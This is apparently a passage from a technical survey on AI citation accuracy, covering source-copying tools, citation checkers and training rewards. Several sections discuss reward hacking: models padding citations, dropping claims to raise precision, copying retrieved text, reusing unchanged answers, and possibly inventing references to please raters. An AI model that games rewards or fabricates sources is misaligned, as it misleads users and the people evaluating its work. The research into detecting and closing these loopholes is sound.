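Software can prevent misquotation by copying each cited passage directly from the source document, so the model doesn't have to reproduce it. Anthropic's Citations API, for example, returns each passage with its location, given as character positions in a plain-text document or page numbers in a PDF. The model can still select the wrong passage, for instance by attaching the exact words of source 2 to a claim from source 1.

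In *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, Szeider (2026) applied the same idea to bibliographic references. A researcher can write an informal note such as "Devlin paper from 2018", and a language model searches DBLP, a database of more than 6 million computer-science publications. When the model finds the paper, it passes only the record's ID to a program, which copies the record from DBLP into a file. The authors, title and year therefore never pass through the model.

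Szeider tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 104 deliberately vague references, three times each. The table shows the average results. In the middle column, the model searched DBLP but wrote out the reference itself.

| Result | Web search only | DBLP search, model writes the reference | DBLP search, software copies the record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully correct | 28.2% | 47.1% | 82.7% |
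| Wrong paper | 18.6% | 15.1% | 15.7% |
| Not found | 30.1% | 1.3% | 1.6% |
| Missing details or authors | 16.4% | 36.5% | 0% |
| False details | 6.7% | 0% | 0% |

With only web search, the model sometimes replaced an unfamiliar name with a more common one, turning "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" into "Manal Abu Hammad". When given DBLP records, it added no false details but often left out page numbers or identifiers. Having software copy the record instead fixed these omissions.

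Szeider used DBLP as the standard of correctness, so the copied record was correct by design whenever the model chose the right paper, and the 82.7% measures how often it did. Many of the wrong choices came from notes that could refer to several papers, and in normal use the model could ask the researcher which one they meant. Even a perfect record shows only that a paper exists, not that it supports the sentence citing it.

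### Citing sentences or paragraphs

A citation to a short passage is easier to read but may leave out necessary context. Suppose one sentence of source 1 gives the trial's enrollment as 400 adults and the next gives the fall in blood pressure as 8 points. The paragraph supports a claim that combines these facts, but neither sentence does alone.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?*, tested this with four models of 8 to 120 billion parameters. They divided the same long documents into blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 sentences and asked the models to cite blocks. Larger blocks contain more text, so they compared only statements that cited similar amounts, calculated as:

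sentences cited = blocks cited × sentences per block

Four models, each with results for four ranges of cited text, gave 16 comparisons. Blocks of 4 to 8 sentences had the best citation F1 in 12 of them and blocks of 16 or 32 in the other four, so the smallest blocks were never best. Using the block size with the best citations changed overall answer correctness only slightly, by between −2.3% and +4.4%.

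However, the scoring method favours larger blocks, because it counts a block as relevant if any part of it is. Suppose a model cites eight consecutive sentences, three of which are relevant. Precision is 3/8, or 38%, if each sentence is a separate citation, but 100% if all eight are cited as one block.

Wang and colleagues respond that recall doesn't have this bias, since the judge reads all the cited text together. They add that recall fell at the largest block size in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is good evidence that very large blocks cause problems, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement from sentences to paragraphs comes from the scoring.

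Matching the amount of cited text can also mean comparing different kinds of statements. When Llama-70B cited 8 to 15 sentences, its F1 was 0.372 with single-sentence blocks and 0.667 with eight-sentence blocks. Every statement in this group had one citation with the larger blocks, compared with about ten with single sentences. A statement that needs ten separate citations is probably harder to support, so some of the gap in F1 may come from the statements themselves.

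Wang and colleagues did not measure how long readers took to check the citations. Slobodkin and colleagues found that short passages saved time relative to whole documents, but did not compare short passages with paragraphs. A system could cite a paragraph and highlight its most relevant sentence, which would keep the context without making the reader search for the evidence. Neither study tested this combination.

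Benchmark designers also need to choose the block size carefully because it can change which model ranks higher. Among statements that cited 16 to 31 sentences, Llama-8B scored 0.536 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.393 with two-sentence blocks. With four-sentence blocks, Llama-8B scored 0.547 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.694.

### What each method guarantees

Software can guarantee that every citation points to a document in the collection and that every quotation matches the document's text, which is stronger than a good average score. It can't offer the same guarantee that a source supports a claim, because that depends on the meaning of both. Getting evidence that the model used a source requires testing whether the source influenced the output, such as by removing it or by using the planting and value-substitution tests described earlier. In the table, "exists" means that the source is in the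 supplied collection or database, which could itself contain unreliable documents.

| Method | The source exists | The quoted words are in it | It supports the claim | The model used it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Writing text and markers together (LongCite) | Only if software rejects invalid numbers | Yes, if software looks up the numbered sentences | No | No |
| Selecting evidence first | Yes | Yes | No | No, but the model selects the passages before it writes |
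| Matching finished text to quotations | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Combining markers, attention and search (CITENTION) | Yes | Gives no quotation | No | No |
| Removing parts of the context (ContextCite) | Yes | Yes, if software displays the removed text | No | No, but it gives direct evidence of influence |
| Returning exact positions (Citations API) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Copying the bibliographic record by software | Yes | Gives no quotation | No | No |

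## Checking citations and training models to cite correctly

Developers can check citations after a model has written them, or train the model to make fewer mistakes. A full check tests whether the cited URL exists, whether the page supports the claim, and whether another retrieved source would fit better. The third test is the search for misassigned claims described earlier. It repeats the support check on retrieved documents the model didn't cite.

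### Checking that an address exists

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* presents urlhealth, a free tool that requests each cited address and sorts it by the server's reply:

- **Live:** the server returns a page.
- **Dead:** the server can't find the page, but the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, has an old copy.
- **Probably invented:** the server can't find the page and the archive has no copy.
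- **Unknown:** anything else, such as a timeout or a block on automated visitors.

The range of 3–13% for invented addresses, given earlier, came from a similar check of ten commercial systems from 2025. Up to another 7% of their addresses were for pages that no longer existed. Dead pages suggest that a system searched the web but used an out-of-date index, while an invented address suggests that the model didn't copy it from a search result. The paper calls its estimates lower bounds, but they could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as invented.

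The researchers then let three models use urlhealth while answering 435 questions, so that they could replace bad addresses before finishing.

| Model | Broken addresses without the tool | Broken addresses with the tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The true rates with the tool are probably one or two percentage points higher for each model. Between 10% and 20% of the addresses were "unknown", and when the researchers opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead.

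A model also has to act on the tool's results. In the final answers of the much smaller GPT-5 nano, 7.5% of addresses were still broken because the model kept proposing ones that the tool had already flagged.

### Moving a citation to a better source

Checking that a link works can't detect a claim assigned to the wrong source, since a link to the wrong blood-pressure trial works as well as a link to the right one. In *CiteFix*, Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran (2025) measured how often this error occurred in a product that answers questions from retrieved documents. Human auditors checked each fact in the answers against its cited documents. If those documents didn't support the fact, the auditors looked for it in the other retrieved documents.

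For the main model, about 80% of the unsupported facts appeared in another retrieved document. The share was between 67% and 91% for the other three models the auditors examined, so most unsupported facts in this product were misassigned rather than invented. But in TrajectoryKit, one of the research agents described earlier, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations.

CiteFix corrects the citations in three steps:

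1. Software splits the answer into facts, using the citation markers as boundaries.
2. It scores every retrieved document against each fact.
3. It replaces the fact's citations with the same number of top-scoring documents.

One of the best scores is also one of the simplest:

score = 0.8 × (words shared by the fact and the document) + 0.2 × (match between the document and the user's question)

This raised the main model's share of correctly cited facts by 13.6%, relative to its starting level, and took about 0.015 seconds per fact. Asking a language model to choose the document took 1.6 seconds and gained only 7%.

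Overall accuracy, which also required answers to be relevant and complete, rose by 15.5%. Most of the published changes in accuracy are multiples of 1/38, which suggests that 38 of the 50 answers passed before the correction and about six more passed afterwards. With so few questions, the gain could partly be chance. The method also made citations worse for the model that originally cited best.

Because CiteFix keeps the number of citations fixed, it can't remove the citation from an invented claim or add a second source to a claim that needs two. If a model invented the claim "The drug halved the number of strokes (source 2)", CiteFix would link it to the closest document.

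### How many flags are right

A detector can catch most bad citations even if most of the citations it flags are good. Suppose a model writes 1,000 citations, of which 8% are bad, and a detector flags 80% of the bad ones and 25% of the good ones. It would flag 64 bad citations and 230 good ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bad citations | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Good citations | 230 | 690 | 920 |
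| Total | 294 | 706 | 1,000 |

Only 64 of the 294 flags (about 22%) are correct. If 40% of the citations were bad, 68% of the same detector's flags would be correct. A detector that looks useful on a weak model may therefore produce mostly false alarms on one that makes fewer citation errors.

Whether 22% precision is good enough depends on how the flagged citations are handled. Deleting them all would remove 230 good citations along with 64 bad ones. Sending them to a person or a stronger judge makes more sense, since it cuts the number to review from 1,000 to 294, and only 2.3% of the unflagged citations are bad.

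Reducing false alarms also helps more than catching every error. If the detector flagged 5% of good citations instead of 25%, 58% of its flags would be right. If it caught all the bad citations but still flagged 25% of the good ones, only 26% would be right.

### Training a model to revise its citations

Developers can train a model in two main ways. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good examples. In *reinforcement learning*, it writes its own answers, a program gives each one a score called a *reward*, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

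*FineRef* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used both. The model first learned, by imitating examples, to write an answer, label the errors in its citations, and then write a corrected answer. To create the examples, one checking model labelled a citation *mismatch* if the passage didn't support the sentence, and another labelled it *irrelevant* if the passage had no bearing on the user's question. GPT-4o wrote the corrections, and software kept only those that improved both the citations and the answer.

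The reinforcement learning stage used three rewards:

- **Accurate labels.** The model earned (right labels − wrong labels) / number of citations. Eight right labels out of ten would earn 0.6.
- **Good text.** The first attempt and the correction each earned +1 if their citations and content passed set thresholds, and −1 otherwise.
- **Improvement.** The correction earned +1 if it was at least as good as the first attempt on both measures, and −1 otherwise.

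A model can earn FineRef's reward for improvement by copying its first answer unchanged, because the copy is "at least as good" as the original. The trained model still made real corrections, which raised its citation F1 on ALCE's factual questions from 77.4 for first attempts to 84.7 for corrected answers. CaLF, a rival training method in which the model writes each answer once, scored 81.5. FineRef's advantage therefore came from the revision, which also requires the model to write more text.

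The labels may discourage models from making claims that combine sources. The checker compares a sentence with each cited passage separately, but a claim like "The smaller trial produced the larger fall (sources 1 and 2)" can only be checked against both passages together. The checker would probably label both citations as mismatches, even though they are correct.

### Giving markers the content of their documents

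In a standard model, the marker [2] has the same initial representation whatever the second document contains. Yu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *C2-Cite*, tried to change this. A model represents each token by a list of numbers called an *embedding*. C2-Cite gives each marker the average embedding of the *N* tokens in its document:

marker = (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N) / N

As the model writes, a small classifier determines whether the next token should be a citation. If so, the model compares its current activation with the marker for each document on the list and gives the closest matches the highest probabilities. It can't cite any other document.

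Averaging works best when documents cover different subjects. Reports of the two blood-pressure trials would share most of their words, so their averages might be almost identical even though one gives 8 points as its result and the other 12. The method may therefore work worst on the documents whose claims a model is most likely to assign to the wrong source.

On Llama 3 8B, C2-Cite averaged a citation F1 of 53.2 across three ALCE datasets, compared with 50.3 for the best rival method. Its answer correctness score averaged 24.3, compared with 20.7. On the factual questions, replacing the averaged embeddings with ordinary ones cut citation F1 from 75.3 to 48.8, which shows that the trained model relied on the averaged embeddings.

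### Rewarding necessary and sufficient evidence

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, built a reward from the model's own probabilities, with no human labels or outside judge. Let *r* be a statement, *C* the full context and *E* the cited sentences. The citation is *necessary* if removing *E* makes the statement much less likely, and *sufficient* if *E* alone keeps it likely:

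necessity = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

sufficiency = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding them gives the reward:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

The reward can favour extra citations when sources repeat each other. In the earlier example of removing sources, the statement about the 8-point result had a probability of 0.55 without source 1 (the trial), because the news article reports the same result, and 0.02 without either source. If the statement has a probability of 0.58 given only the trial, citing the trial alone gives a reward of log(0.58/0.55), or about 0.05. If it has a probability of 0.60 given only the two sources, citing both gives log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, so the reward strongly favours adding the second-hand citation to the news article.

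Chuang and colleagues started from the 8-billion-parameter LongCite model, which had a citation F1 of 73.8 in their tests. They raised the score to 77.5 by sampling ten sets of citations for each statement and keeping the one with the highest reward. Training the model to prefer the better sets raised the score to 77.9 without the extra sampling, and combining the two methods raised it to 79.1. Answer quality barely changed.

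SelfCite comes closer than the other methods to rewarding faithful citation because its reward measures whether the cited text influences the statement. But the SelfCite benchmark measures whether the cited text supports the statement, so the higher scores don't show that faithfulness improved. In Khan and Bhuyan's planting test, rewarding correct answers alone did not make citations more faithful.

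### Rewarding the right choice of source

A reward can also target misassignment directly. *ATTRICITE* (Choi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) hid one citation in a passage from a scientific paper and asked a model to search for the missing work. The model earned 1 if it chose the paper originally cited there and 0 otherwise. It could choose only from papers it had retrieved, so it couldn't invent one.

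This set-up separates failed searches from wrong choices:

accuracy = share of searches that find the paper × share of those in which the model chooses it

If the search finds the right paper 75% of the time and the model then chooses it 80% of the time, accuracy is 60%. Better selection alone could raise accuracy to at most 75%.

Training on only 350 passages raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 49.4% to 59.8%. GPT-5.4 mini scored 63.7% without this training, and Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 72.0%. The model is rewarded only for choosing the paper that the human author cited, even if another paper supports the passage equally well. Scientists also often cite the wrong work, so the reward sometimes counts a wrong citation as correct.

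### Earning the reward without citing better

A model can raise its citation precision by making fewer or safer claims. If eight of the ten citations in a report support their claims, precision is 80%. Keeping only the three safest claims could raise it to 100% without improving any citation. Rewards that also measure answer quality, like FineRef's, discourage this.

The evidence that models avoid citation errors by citing less is mostly indirect. In the urlhealth study, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 URLs per question without the tool and 11 with it. Some of the reduction in broken links may therefore have come from citing less, although the larger figure comes from a bigger set of questions, and using a tool is different from training on a reward.

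The evidence that models learn to cite too much is clearer. The sets of citations that SelfCite's reward favoured were slightly longer than the originals, so a model could learn to imitate their length instead of their accuracy. To prevent this, Chuang and colleagues added random nearby sentences to the shorter citations in the training examples. They call this step length balancing, and the table shows the results with and without it. The scores are for questions that require several documents, while the lengths cover the whole benchmark.

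| Version of the model | Average citation length, in tokens | Citation precision | Citation F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 83.5 | 77.9 | 64.1 |
| Trained with length balancing | 105.7 | 82.3 | 71.5 |
| Trained without length balancing | 152.9 | 62.9 | 60.5 |

Without balancing, training left the citations worse than before. Citations still grew longer with balancing, but they also became more precise.

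### Rewards for deep research agents

Research agents offer more opportunities for such shortcuts because they choose their own sources. Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining the Evidence*, divided each training question into about ten statements that a full answer should establish. A statement counts only if the agent names the people or things involved, the cited pages support it, and other supported statements connect it to the final answer. The reward is:

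reward = 0.7 × correct + 0.3 × correct × share

"Correct" is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Share" is the fraction of statements that count, scaled so that the best of several attempts gets 1. An agent therefore gets no reward for well-cited statements that lead to a wrong answer.

Zhang and colleagues closed two loopholes. They counted at most 20 web addresses per answer, so that an agent couldn't gain by citing pages in bulk. They also required supported statements to connect to the final answer, and found that without this requirement, agents learned to collect supported statements that had nothing to do with it.

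Their results also show the effect of leaving citations out of the reward. The table gives averages for a 30-billion-parameter agent on questions that every version of it answered.

| Training | Pages cited | Supported statements, of about ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 3.8 | 6.2 |
| Reward for correct answers | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| Reward for answers and citations | 4.3 | 6.6 |

The judge reads all the cited pages together, so an agent that cites both blood-pressure trials but swaps their links would still receive the full reward. Training with this reward encourages agents to find and cite evidence, but it can't teach them to attach each link to the right claim.

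In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe another shortcut, copying retrieved text word for word to get high citation precision. During training, a language model compares several answers and writes new scoring criteria, including penalties for shortcuts like this. Reinforcement learning raised their agent's score on scientific questions from 72.3 to 88.3, but it combined several rewards, so the gain can't be credited to the citation reward.

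The weight of a citation reward matters too. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses this formula:

R = 0.5 × content + 0.2 × format + 0.2 × citations + 0.1 × search

An agent could ignore citations and still earn up to 80% of the reward. Whether it would do so depends on how much effort citing takes away from the other parts.

Training examples can also teach the wrong habit before any reward applies. *QUEST* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to add links to finished answers, then trained an agent to imitate the results. GPT-5 mini worked from a record of the pages visited, so the links may well be correct, but the examples don't show an agent choosing a source as it writes. A later training stage used a fact-checking reward. The agent scored 30.7% on Mind2Web 2, a benchmark that requires answers backed by citations, but that score covers the answers as well as the citations, so it isn't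 a citation accuracy rate.

### Do rewards cause invented references?

People who rate answers may prefer those with more references without checking whether the references exist. If so, training on their preferences could teach a model to invent sources. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested this idea on 12 open models without web search. Some were *base* models, which had only learned to predict text, and others were *post-trained* to follow instructions. All 12 answered 900 questions about law, science and medicine, a third of which had no real source to cite.

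| Prompt | Base models | Post-trained models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No request for citations | 9.0% | 34.2% |
| Request for citations | 0.8% | 73.7% |

The figures are estimated shares of answers with at least one invented reference. Post-trained models asked for a longer answer, with no mention of citations, had a rate of only about 45%, so length alone doesn't explain the increase. When Naboulsi added three more models, the pattern for post-trained models held, but the only new base model invented more references when asked for citations.

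Part of the increase may come from counting answers that contain a fake reference instead of counting the fake references themselves. An answer with more references is more likely to contain at least one fake, even if each reference is as reliable as before.

Naboulsi also trained a simple program to judge answers only by surface features of their citations. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations. A careless rater could also reward answers for having more citations, but this result doesn't show that the real raters did.

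Two results count against rewards as the main cause. Most of the rise in invented references appeared after supervised fine-tuning, before preference training. Naboulsi had also predicted that post-training would have the largest effect on questions about obscure but real works, but it did not. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, since models that simply follow instructions would also produce more references when asked. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, rewarding one for the number of citations and the other for citations that pass a check.
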